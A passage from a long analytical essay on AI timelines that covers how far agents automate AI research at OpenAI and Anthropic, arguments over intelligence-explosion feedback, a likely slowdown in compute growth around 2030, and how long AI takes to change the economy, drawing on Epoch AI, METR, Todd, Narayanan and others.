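Results also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models and delivers their answers to users. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March doesn't measure capability alone. If researchers had learned which jobs to keep for themselves, that would explain some of the improvement.

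Agents do even less to decide what to research. In September OpenAI reported that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote, and that people still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that the researchers OpenAI interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". The researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra.

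That limit may not last. The same interviewees said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, and one had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. The Rundown AI reported that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counted as leading when it completed most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the figure.

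These reports show AI research becoming easier to automate so quickly that automating it seems unlikely to take decades more. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Erdil could accept that date and still keep his own forecast if chips for experiments, or work outside AI research, then limited progress.

### Tadepalli's arithmetic

Karthik Tadepalli uses OpenAI's survey of its researchers to argue that agents speed up the researchers' work far less than one might expect from the hours the agents run. According to The Rundown AI, agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day in October. But among the 101 people surveyed, the median respondent would give up only 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to keep frontier agents.

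Tadepalli got the figure of about 1.3 from Greenblatt's formula, by which losing 30% of compute does as much harm as slowing every researcher by that factor. The headcount answer gives about the same figure, provided that people working in parallel add less than their numbers suggest, so that quadrupling a team only does as much as doubling its speed. Under the same assumptions, a company whose researchers were seven times as fast because of AI should prefer losing 98% of them to losing the AI. Tadepalli doubts that anyone at Anthropic would agree to that, so he rejects the sevenfold speed-up he had used in an earlier article.

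He has an explanation for why researchers report much larger numbers. He wrote his first article about METR's findings in eight hours and thinks it would have taken a full working week without AI, a fivefold gain, but AI doesn't speed up most of his work that much. People's answers may also depend on the units. Someone who would report being 12 times as productive might hesitate to say they were 1,100% more productive.

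The survey has weaknesses too. The question was hypothetical, and its baseline was work with GPT-5.2 rather than work without AI. If GPT-5.2 made researchers, say, 1.5 times as fast, the total speed-up compared with working without AI would be about 2.

Tadepalli also argues that Anthropic has probably given its researchers more chips for experiments. Doubling experiment compute alone would make overall progress about 1.24 times as fast. This follows from the formula if methods supply two-thirds of progress, since 2^0.45 ≈ 1.37 and 1/3 + 2/3 × 1.37 ≈ 1.24. A labour speed-up of 1.3 would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

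But Tadepalli's two numbers do not fully explain METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast. Together they make methods improve about 1.6 times as fast and overall progress about 1.4 times as fast. For overall progress to be twice as fast, researchers would have to be about three times as fast with doubled experiment compute, and more than five times as fast without it. So the extra chips greatly reduce the speed-up that AI must have provided, but that speed-up is still well above 1.3 unless METR overestimated the acceleration. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be a little higher than 1.3.

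### How strong the feedback is

In September 2026 the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam made a broader case against an intelligence explosion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). He accepts that AI is helping to improve AI and expects very fast progress by the standards of almost any other technology. But he estimates that this feedback would have to be five to ten times as strong just to sustain itself.

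In such a weak loop, a 10% improvement in AI might speed up research enough to produce a further improvement of 1 or 2%. Each later improvement would again be a tenth or a fifth as large as the one before, for a total of between 11 and 12.5%. If every improvement were as large as the one before, the total would keep growing.

Naam argues mostly from diminishing returns. As the easier ideas run out, keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, so laboratories may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. Real research is also harder than benchmarks, so an impressive benchmark score may bring only a small gain in practice. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same, and he asks for better data.

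He also argued that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's report on Anthropic, published less than six weeks later, weakens that argument. It weakens his estimate of the feedback less, because a company can double its pace by adding chips as well as by using better AI, and a single doubling does not amount to runaway acceleration.

Even if Naam is right, full automation could still arrive before 2040. Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published the essay, was agnostic about an explosion and wondered how much the question matters in practice. He thinks AI is improving so quickly that it will look "godlike" by 2040 with or without one. A weak feedback loop leads to Erdil's date only if ordinary progress is also slow to supply what other jobs need.

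In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson, now at the research group Forethought, examines another reason the feedback could be weaker than it looks. He notes that some methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In his invented example, a technique makes a run of 10²⁰ FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. If the stock of chips stopped growing, training runs could no longer grow as they used to and would stop bringing extra gains of this kind. Past progress in methods would then overstate what AI research could achieve by itself.

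Davidson agrees that this counts against a software-only explosion but thinks the effect is small. He guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, and training runs grow little in that time. If the benefit in his example rises smoothly with the size of a run, doubling the run increases the benefit by only about 8%. This is a fair answer to one objection, but it depends on that guess, and he wants companies to publish the data. It doesn't address the shortage of chips for experiments.

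### From AI research to other work

A company that had fully automated AI research would still need to produce AI that was good at everything else. Tadepalli points out that the AI Futures Project treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to TED-AI as one more milestone of AI research. People with long timelines usually dispute this, because they expect AI to be held back by the need to collect data in other fields. METR's findings have no bearing on that dispute. Tadepalli finds it plausible that tasks without clear measures of success will be a bottleneck, but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a side.

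Kokotajlo expects the step to be short. He told Patel that progress would probably accelerate a great deal once AI research was fully automated. AI's current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a person does, would "melt away relatively quickly", leaving AI that learns quickly from many kinds of experience. If so, a new ability would no longer require a thousandfold increase in computation, and Erdil's second premise would be false. People show that such efficient learning is possible, but it is much less certain that automated researchers could work out how to achieve it within a year or two.

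Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, yet he agrees with much of Erdil's description of current AI. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that models are still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but cannot edit his videos. He argues that AI research is one of the exceptions because, as in mathematics, a machine can check many of the results. A researcher can measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how quickly it masters a new video game. Improvements found this way tend to help with other tasks too. Engineers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to translate text, but it also works for images. He expects AI that is good at AI research to make as much progress in a single year as was made from GPT-3 to GPT-6.

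Cindy Wu, one of the critics he answers, objects that choosing the measure is most of the work. Developers have to turn vague goals into something that a model can improve on without cheating, and they need data to do it. Patel replies with a study he did with Jerry Han, a Princeton student. It compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, than better model designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and AI-generated text. Machine learning researchers can work on both without expertise in other fields, so an automated researcher presumably could too.

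This reply seriously weakens the idea that AI research cannot supply data, but it is strongest for subjects that people have already written about at length, because filtering requires existing text. Erdil argued in 2025 that many human skills have no good training data at all. Few people write down how they calm an angry customer or how they can feel that a bolt is about to strip its thread. AI companies would have to collect that experience from workers or robots, and faster AI researchers would shorten the wait only if they found ways for models to learn from much less of it.

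The physical part of Erdil's case has also become narrower, by his own account. He expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed by the end of 2027, so his median for full automation leaves about 13 years between robots doing simple chores and robots doing the last manual jobs.

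## Whether growth in computing power slows around 2030

Besiroglu expected growth in computing power to slow, and many people with much shorter timelines expect the same. AI companies have been adding chips, money and researchers far faster than the world economy grows, which nobody can do for long. If this growth slows around 2030 and AGI has not arrived by then, later progress will be slower, and a forecaster's remaining probability will spread over the late 2030s and beyond. This expected slowdown is why many forecasts have a long tail. Erdil gave the idea some weight in Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, where he expected the trends in AI's economic impact to slow by default.

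### Four fast years and ten slow ones

Growth of 2.5 times a year, about the current rate for new AI chips, multiplies computing power by 39 in four years, or 1.6 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If growth then fell to 1.4 times a year, the next ten years would multiply computing power by only 29, or 1.5 orders of magnitude. The 1.4 figure is illustrative, but it is close to the rate at which chips become more cost-effective. In this example, the decade to 2040 would bring slightly less growth than the four years before it.

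Better methods also increase effective compute. If they keep making each operation three times as effective every year, roughly the recent rate, effective compute still grows 4.2-fold a year after 2030 and the slowdown is mild. But if a shortage of chips for experiments slows progress in methods as much, proportionally, as chip growth slows, methods improve only 1.5-fold a year and effective compute only about doubles each year.

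| Case | Growth per year, before and after 2030 | Orders of magnitude, 2026–2030 | Orders of magnitude, 2030–2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 2.5-fold, then 1.4-fold | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Chips and methods, only chips slow | 7.5-fold, then 4.2-fold | 3.5 | 6.2 |
| Chips and methods, both slow | 7.5-fold, then 2.1-fold | 3.5 | 3.2 |

A hypothetical forecaster who has little idea how much more effective compute AGI needs might spread her probability evenly between zero and ten orders of magnitude above the 2026 level. If today's growth continued, she would give AGI a nearly 9% chance of arriving in each year and be certain of it before 2038. If progress in both chips and algorithms slows in 2030, the yearly chance drops to about 3%, and she puts a third of her probability after 2040. If only chip progress slows, she puts just 3% there. The chance that AGI arrives after 2040 therefore depends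 mostly on whether algorithmic progress slows too.

Even if growth in computing power and algorithmic progress both slow, her median moves by only three years, from late 2031 to late 2034. For a median of 2040 in that case, she would have to expect AGI to need about 6.7 orders of magnitude, which developers would reach by late 2033 at today's rates. If algorithms kept improving as before, she would have to expect 9.7, which developers would reach in early 2037 at today's rates. A slowdown in computing power can therefore move a forecast from about 2034 to 2040, but only if it also slows algorithmic progress.

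### Money, factories and power

Budgets may reach their limit before any physical constraint does. In *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on the LessWrong forum, Nesov (2025) calculated that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing 3.55-fold a year, while their cost grew 2.35-fold. At that rate, a system costing about $25 billion in 2026 would be followed by one costing $140 billion in 2028 and another costing $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought the 2028 figure borderline plausible and the 2030 figure out of reach unless AI had become far more capable by then. Once budgets stop rising, training compute can grow only as computing gets cheaper, at about 1.4-fold a year. Training compute was on course to grow 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and at the slower rate another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

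One commenter thought this too pessimistic and expected computing power to grow about 1.56-fold a year, with chip production rising 30% and the hardware improving 20%. At that rate, the next 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years instead of 22.

In his guide for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (updated October 2026), Todd gets almost the same rate from the supply of chip factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the leading AI chips. Their output has grown much faster than chip production as a whole because TSMC could shift advanced capacity to them from phones, which used to take most of it. AI chips now take about half of that capacity, so after one more doubling their growth will depend on new factories. Those factories need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and only ASML makes the kind they need. Todd thinks that ASML at full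 capacity might support only 20% more chips each year from 2029. If chips also improve by 30% a year, computing power grows by about 50% a year.

Todd estimates that progress which used to take two years would take three to five after the slowdown. A simple calculation gives roughly the same range. If growth in computing power falls from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, two years' growth in effective compute would take 2.9 years if methods keep improving threefold a year, and 5.4 years if their improvement also slows to 1.5-fold. Todd's estimate rises to between five and seven years if the research workforce also stops growing quickly. The workforce can't keep growing at its recent rate, because the supply of talent would eventually run out. OpenAI, for example, grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025.

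Electricity is a problem of a similar size. At current levels of sales, AI chips will use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, and another tenfold increase would take 40%. The country could build the power plants, but regulation or a shortage of skilled workers might delay construction.

Bigger projects also take longer to finish. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors unsure of their returns will expand in steps, waiting to see how each generation of products sells before paying for the next. Longer training runs, a smaller source of growth, are close to their limit. Epoch AI calculates that they have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile. On current trends, developers will reach that length around 2027, though they could compensate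 by using more chips at once.

For now, the leading AI companies can increase their computing power faster than the world's supply grows by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the computing power of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their computing power every year while the world's supply triples, a 20% share becomes about 80% within five years. After that, their computing power can grow only as fast as the world's supply. Keeping up fourfold growth would then require the world to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

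Epoch does not expect progress to stop abruptly in 2029, however, because companies would keep adding chips even if their spending stopped rising. When the stock of chips triples in a year, two-thirds of it is new. Suppose companies then hold their annual spending constant, new chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, and the old ones keep running. The stock grows 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third. Growth would therefore take several years to fall to 1.4-fold, so the worked example slightly overstates the effect by assuming a sudden drop.

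### Chips, data centres and debt in 2026

Growth in AI computing power has slowed since 2023, but it is unclear whether it is still slowing. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold AI chips had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips appears in its accounts.

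| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power of newly sold AI chips, since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
| Total computing capacity, latest year | 2.6-fold |
| Total capacity for running AI agents, latest year | 4.6-fold |
| Largest single data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3-fold |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4-fold |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | 3-fold |

Most of the later figures come from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The capacity for running agents can grow faster than the count of operations because it depends on memory and the connections between chips as well as arithmetic speed. The data centre figure is converted from Epoch AI's finding that the record has doubled every seven months. By November the largest site was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A big Huawei site in Inner Mongolia had only about 7% of its capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so if American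 companies slowed down, no equally large Chinese build-out would continue.

Most of the evidence of strain is financial. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, the companies would have to draw on savings, borrow or find new investors. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread to others.

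According to Bank of England figures reported in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before, and their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. The Bank expects the industry to need more finance in 2027, and says the commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue. Investors are already nervous, and in one week of November companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in value before prices partly recovered.

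The Bank warned of fragility but did not predict that funding would stop. Still, a financial crisis in 2027 or 2028 could slow growth in computing power before limits on factories or power stations did.

### From slower computing to later capabilities

The most explicit attempt to turn a slowdown into dates is by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They start from the observation that METR's time horizon and OpenAI's computing power both grew at steady exponential rates until 2025. Their model has two equations:

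time horizon = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is the computation used for training, E is the computation used for experiments, and A measures how good the methods are, so A × C is effective compute. The second equation gives how fast methods improve. A larger λ means extra experiments help more, and a larger β means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster.

Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. That rate is constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If companies divide their chips between training and experiments in fixed proportions, methods and training compute both grow at rates proportional to the growth rate of total compute. If F is a power law, the time horizon does too, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

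Whitfill and colleagues checked the power law on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but share the same training methods. Over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, the relationship between compute and time horizon was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. A tenfold increase in compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. They do not regard the test as decisive, because the line flattened somewhat for the largest models and the test covered only two families.

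They then use OpenAI's own forecast of its spending on computing up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes one-month software tasks half the time then arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the same milestone is delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after growth has slowed. If the flattening in the largest models is real, the delays grow, from two years to seven for one-week tasks at 50% reliability.

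The model leaves out labour, whether human or AI, and so rules out a software-only singularity. It is also hard to reconcile with later data. According to 80,000 Hours, time horizons doubled every seven months before 2024 and have doubled every four months since. If growth in time horizons were strictly proportional to growth in compute, a company whose compute had been growing fourfold a year would have needed 11-fold annual growth to produce that change. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew only about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025.

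Todd attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Reinforcement learning used a tiny share of training compute in 2024 and now uses most of it. Companies can make that shift only once, so some of the extra speed may fade even before chips become scarce. Still, a new method has sped up progress without a matching rise in compute, and the forecasting model does not account for that.

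The delay to the one-month milestone may already be out of date. By September 2026, the best AI models could succeed half the time on tasks of more than 16 hours. Reaching a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, would take fewer than three and a half more doublings. That would happen by late 2027 at the current pace and by the autumn of 2028 at the older one, so AI would probably reach the milestone by about the time the slowdown began. The model's longer delays could still apply to whatever AI has to learn after that.

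### What a date of 2040 has to assume

Forecasters with short timelines have an answer to each part of the slowdown argument. If spending on chips and data centres doubled every year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030. Todd calculates that if AI revenue kept growing as it has since 2022, it would reach $10 trillion at about the same time, just enough to cover that spending. TSMC has invested only $150 billion in the past five years, so customers with trillions to spend could pay for many more factories. They could also pay two or three times as much for electricity, because it is a small part of the cost of running AI.

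Todd guesses that AI earning $10 trillion a year would be close to AGI. A shortage of money is therefore most likely if AI has disappointed its customers, and AGI would then probably be some way off even with more chips. Anyone who uses the slowdown to support a date of 2040 has to assume that revenue falls well below its trend, or that ASML and its suppliers cannot expand quickly however much they are paid. The second assumption seems quite reasonable for a few years but much less so for a decade.

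More efficient algorithms and models could also make up for some of the missing chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* expects a shortage of computing for agents soon, but also expects smaller, cheaper models to match today's best ones quickly. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicted that limits on compute would somewhat slow the growth of time horizons, and that companies would partly compensate by investing more in better algorithms. A slowdown in computing would also take time to affect AI progress. Another commenter on Nesov's post guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding chips and staff altogether, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall by half. If so, a sharp slowdown in computing by 2029 would not be obvious in AI progress until 2031 or 2032.

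Whitfill and colleagues also ran their model with human researchers included. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%, so ordinary hiring hardly helps. Their estimates imply that if growth in compute fell from 2.5-fold to 1.4-fold a year, research labour would have to grow about 5.3-fold a year to keep time horizons lengthening at the old pace, which is faster than any company can hire. AI agents might supply the labour, since the capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in the latest year, but that growth comes partly from new chips and would slow along with them.

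Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) goes further and argues there is a good chance that AI could keep speeding up its own research without more chips. Anyone who forecasts 2040 because of the slowdown has to reject this and assume that researchers find fewer better methods when they can run fewer experiments. In the worked example, a third of the probability falls after 2040 with that assumption, and almost none does without it.

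The remaining objection is that a slowdown starting in 2029 or 2030 would come too late to prevent AGI in 2028, and computing power still has a lot of growth to come before the slowdown. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that there would be enough chips by 2030 for a training run of about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, some 45,000 times as large as GPT-4's, with a range of 5,000 to 300,000 times. The AI Futures Project's model already includes a gradual slowdown in compute growth. Even so, 80,000 Hours reported in October that the project's forecasters expected an automated coder around 2027 to 2030, and AI better than human experts at almost all cognitive tasks one to three years after that. They have since moved their dates earlier. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 has to think that AI will still be unable to automate research when growth slows, or that automating research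 will lead to much less progress than these forecasters expect.

Todd takes the slowdown seriously but still thinks transformative AI is more likely than not to arrive before 2036. Assuming no major pause, he very roughly gives a 40% chance that AI will have transformative effects within the next few years, and a 30% chance that progress will start to slow around 2029 but AI will still have those effects before 2036. The remaining 30% includes a future in which AI masters well-defined tasks but the economy cannot supply enough computing power for the rest, and life looks fairly normal for decades. He says these estimates can easily change by 25 percentage points from day to day.

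## How long capable AI takes to change the economy

Even if chips stay plentiful and AI learns to do every job, the economy might take years to change. A forecast of 2040 can therefore refer to when AI will be able to do certain work or to when its use will have changed the world. Erdil's 2040 date for full automation, the LEAP panel's 2050 date for AGI and the AI researchers' 2047 date for HLMI are all forecasts of ability. Forecasts of economic growth or transformative AI concern effects, though the model behind Cotra's 2040 date estimated only when there would be enough computation for training and had no separate step for adoption.

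Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and a ten-year lag would date transformative AI to 2040, as would someone who expects AGI in 2040 and almost no lag. The two would disagree about most of what happens before then.

### From invention to reorganised work

The best-known argument for a long lag is *AI as Normal Technology* by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Narayanan compares the eventual change to the industrial revolution, so he is also forecasting transformative AI, but he expects it to arrive gradually.

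The argument divides the path from laboratory to economy into four stages, each with its own speed limits. The table follows Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, which are based on the essay.

| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Language models | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Innovation, or turning methods into products | An AI code editor | Unreliability, and the last details of making a product work |
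| Early adoption by individuals | People building simple apps with AI | Learning curves and safety |
| Adaptation by organisations and society | Software tailored to each user | Reorganising firms, laws and norms |

Reliability is a problem at the product stage because agents with the same average accuracy can differ in how predictably they fail. In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan gave the example of an agent that is 70% accurate. If it always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks, a firm can give it those tasks without checking the results, but if it fails unpredictably on 30% of attempts at any task, someone has to check everything. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen sharply while reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

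Slow adoption can also slow the earlier stages. Narayanan argues that developers have already used most of what AI can learn from the internet, so it now has to learn by doing. Self-driving cars took decades partly because they needed driving experience to become safe, but had to be fairly safe before anyone would let them on the road.

His main comparison for the last stage is the electrification of factories, which took about 40 years. Owners could replace a steam engine with an electric motor fairly easily, but they gained little because the machines stayed where the old engine's drive shafts had required them to be. The large gains came after owners rearranged their factories around the flow of production and changed how people worked. Institutions can change even more slowly. Air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although everyone can see the harm in not modernising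 it.

Software shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Narayanan divides a software engineer's work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering something the engineer can take responsibility for. Writing and debugging code took up perhaps a third of the job. If AI did that third instantly, the whole job would go only 1.5 times as fast, and he thinks the other two parts are growing.

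He also points out that employment of radiologists has risen since 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that they would soon be obsolete, and that employment of translators has held steady through a decade of near-human machine translation. These cases show that people can keep their jobs after AI can do many of their tasks, but they are weaker evidence for a long lag than they seem, because radiologists have adopted AI enthusiastically.

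Narayanan thinks existing models are already capable enough to transform the economy, but that the remaining obstacles will take "a couple of decades" to clear, which means the mid-2040s. Erdil, by contrast, thinks AI still lacks abilities most jobs need. Their dates are fairly close, but neither forecast supports the other, because each man gives a reason for delay that the other considers secondary.

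The pair have been reluctant to give dates. In 2025 they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that when the forecasters behind *AI 2027* asked them what 2027 would look like, they said it would look pretty much like 2025, and declined to describe 2035 or 2045. They call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". In a footnote, they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement by automating AI research.

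Their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), came out on 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report on Anthropic. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit the transformation more than capabilities do. They have founded a research organisation, STABL, to study such bottlenecks. In its first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents had written. STABL's founders also want to shorten the delays, for instance by finding faster ways to test drugs, so they don't treat the "couple of decades" as fixed.

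### When growth passes 5% a year

Economic growth is a clearer measure of AI's effects than "transformation". In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, Erdil and Matthew Barnett, both then at Epoch, forecast when growth would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. They didn't specify whether they meant American or world GDP. Erdil's median was about 35 years away, around 2060, and Barnett's was 10 to 15 years away, or 2035 to 2040.

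They agreed on how AI would raise growth. Both expected most of the value to come from AI doing ordinary work throughout the economy, and little of it from what Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. Barnett noted that biological researchers, for example, earn only a small fraction of the economy's total pay. The two men differed over how soon AI could do the ordinary work. Barnett put the necessary capabilities 10 to 15 years away, perhaps less. Erdil saw no trend in agency and common sense to compare with the progress in mathematics, and thought AI able to do any remote job was about 30 years away. (He gave Patel an earlier date, around 2045, in the same year.)

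Erdil allowed only about five years between AI that can do all remote work and growth above 5%. He forecast late growth because he expected that capability to arrive late. His median for full automation is now 2040, so with the same gap, growth would exceed 5% by the mid-2040s at the latest.

Barnett separated capability from effect more explicitly when he turned to a higher threshold, growth of 30% a year. Even if AI matched people at everything and was cheap to run, he was only 70 to 80% sure that growth would reach 30%. Taking the middle of that range,

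P(30% growth by year t) = 0.75 × P(capability by year t)

The chance of growth reaches 50% only when the chance of the capability reaches 67%. Even with no adoption lag, this can push the median date for growth well past the median date for the capability. Barnett's median for 30% growth was 20 years or slightly more, compared with 10 to 15 years for the capability. A forecaster can give a late median date for economic effects because she expects a delay or because she doubts the effects will ever come, and the date alone doesn't show which.

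New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) reproduces the summary of a talk in which the economist Tyler Cowen said human bottlenecks would limit AI to raising growth from about 2% to about 2.5% a year. If that increase began now, the economy of 2040 would be only about 7% larger than it would be with 2% growth. On Cowen's numbers, even if AI learned every job by 2030, there would be no explosive growth in 2040 or at any later date.

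### How GATE links investment to growth

Epoch AI has also built an economic model of the whole process, *GATE* (2025). In the model, society invests in chips and research, which increase effective compute. Some of that compute trains AI that can do more kinds of tasks. The rest runs AI workers, which raise output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research.

The model assumes that AI can do every task once training compute is large enough. Between the first task and the last, the automated share rises in a straight line with each order of magnitude. In simplified form,

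share of tasks automated = 1 − log₁₀(C_full ÷ C) ÷ G

where C is effective training compute, C_full is the amount needed for full automation, and G is the number of orders of magnitude between the first task and the last. Epoch calls G the FLOP gap. C_full largely determines when automation finishes, and G determines how long it takes. If effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year, about the recent rate for chips and methods together, a gap of four orders of magnitude takes 4.6 years to cross and a gap of eight takes just over nine. If growth slows to 2.1-fold, even the smaller gap takes more than 12.

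The effect on output depends on how badly the economy needs the tasks that AI can't yet do. GATE combines labour on all tasks into one total:

effective labour = (average of Tᵢ^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Tᵢ is the total labour on task i, from people and AI together, and ρ is a negative number that makes the tasks with the least labour count most. In the table, ρ is −1, an illustrative choice, and AI labour is assumed to be unlimited on any task AI can do.

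| Share of tasks automated | Effective labour if people move to the remaining tasks | Effective labour if nobody changes task |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 90% | 100 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 10,000 times | 100 times |

The last few tasks matter a great deal, but even if laws and habits permanently reserved one task in ten for people, effective labour would still grow tenfold or more. Cowen's forecast requires tasks to be much harder to substitute for one another than this assumes. In the extreme case, where the substitution parameter ρ is minus infinity and no workers switch tasks, automating 90% of the work adds nothing to output.

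In GATE, the world can assemble enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, or by about 2045, even on conservative assumptions about research. During automation, the economy grows at 2 to 20 times its recent average of roughly 3% a year. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that world output still grows by 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, even with three kinds of friction included, one of which is a rule that no worker ever changes task.

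Besides C_full, G and ρ, the accompanying paper, *GATE* (2025), lets users change the returns to research and the cost of building quickly, which slows the growth of capital. By Epoch AI's formula for ordinary capital, with a one-year adjustment time, spending an amount equal to the existing stock in a year enlarges it by 73%. Spending four times the stock enlarges it by only 200%, because half the money goes to the extra cost of building quickly.

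Epoch advises against reading GATE's results as precise predictions. Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* points out that the model's default settings imply world growth of 23% in 2027. Under those settings, the world also spends 20% of its output, nearly $20 trillion a year, on AI from the start, whereas actual spending on chips and data centres may reach $1 trillion in 2027. GATE also assumes that a single planner makes the decisions and knows what automation will eventually be worth, which real investors don't.

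The model also lets AI software replace people at physical tasks without robots, and it ignores any shortage of training data. Both simplifications make its dates too early. It also leaves out progress in other technologies, which makes its growth too slow. Most important here, GATE has no stage in which firms work out how to use AI, so its 2045 date is much closer to a date for when AI becomes capable than to a forecast like Narayanan's.

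### Revenue, use and productivity

Measured by revenue, adoption has been faster than sceptics expected. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. In 2023 Erdil thought leading AI companies might earn $30 billion or $100 billion a year in ten years. Less than three years later, the largest was earning about $65 billion. In 2025 Erdil said that revenue growth was probably the most informative thing he had got wrong, and more relevant than progress in mathematics.

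Customers normally expect to gain more than they pay, so revenue is a rough minimum for the value they see in AI, although some of it comes from trials that firms will abandon. The two companies' revenue is about 0.1% of world output, which is roughly $100 trillion a year. If that revenue tripled every year, as OpenAI's was doing when Erdil spoke, it would reach 1% of world output in the second half of 2028 and 10% in late 2030. At that rate, its share of the economy would be very small until shortly before it became very large.

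When Todd scored the forecasts in October 2026, AI's effects on GDP and employment were still not large, as we would expect from the data on its use. Narayanan's slides, which predate the latest models, cite an estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI but that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875%, which implies that workers produced about 25% more in each assisted hour. By the end of 2025, people were using AI for 5.7% of work tasks. If the 25% gain still applied, and the share of tasks approximates the share of hours, AI had raised productivity by about 1.4% in total. That is less than half a percentage point a year over the three years since ChatGPT appeared, which ordinary fluctuations in productivity can easily hide.

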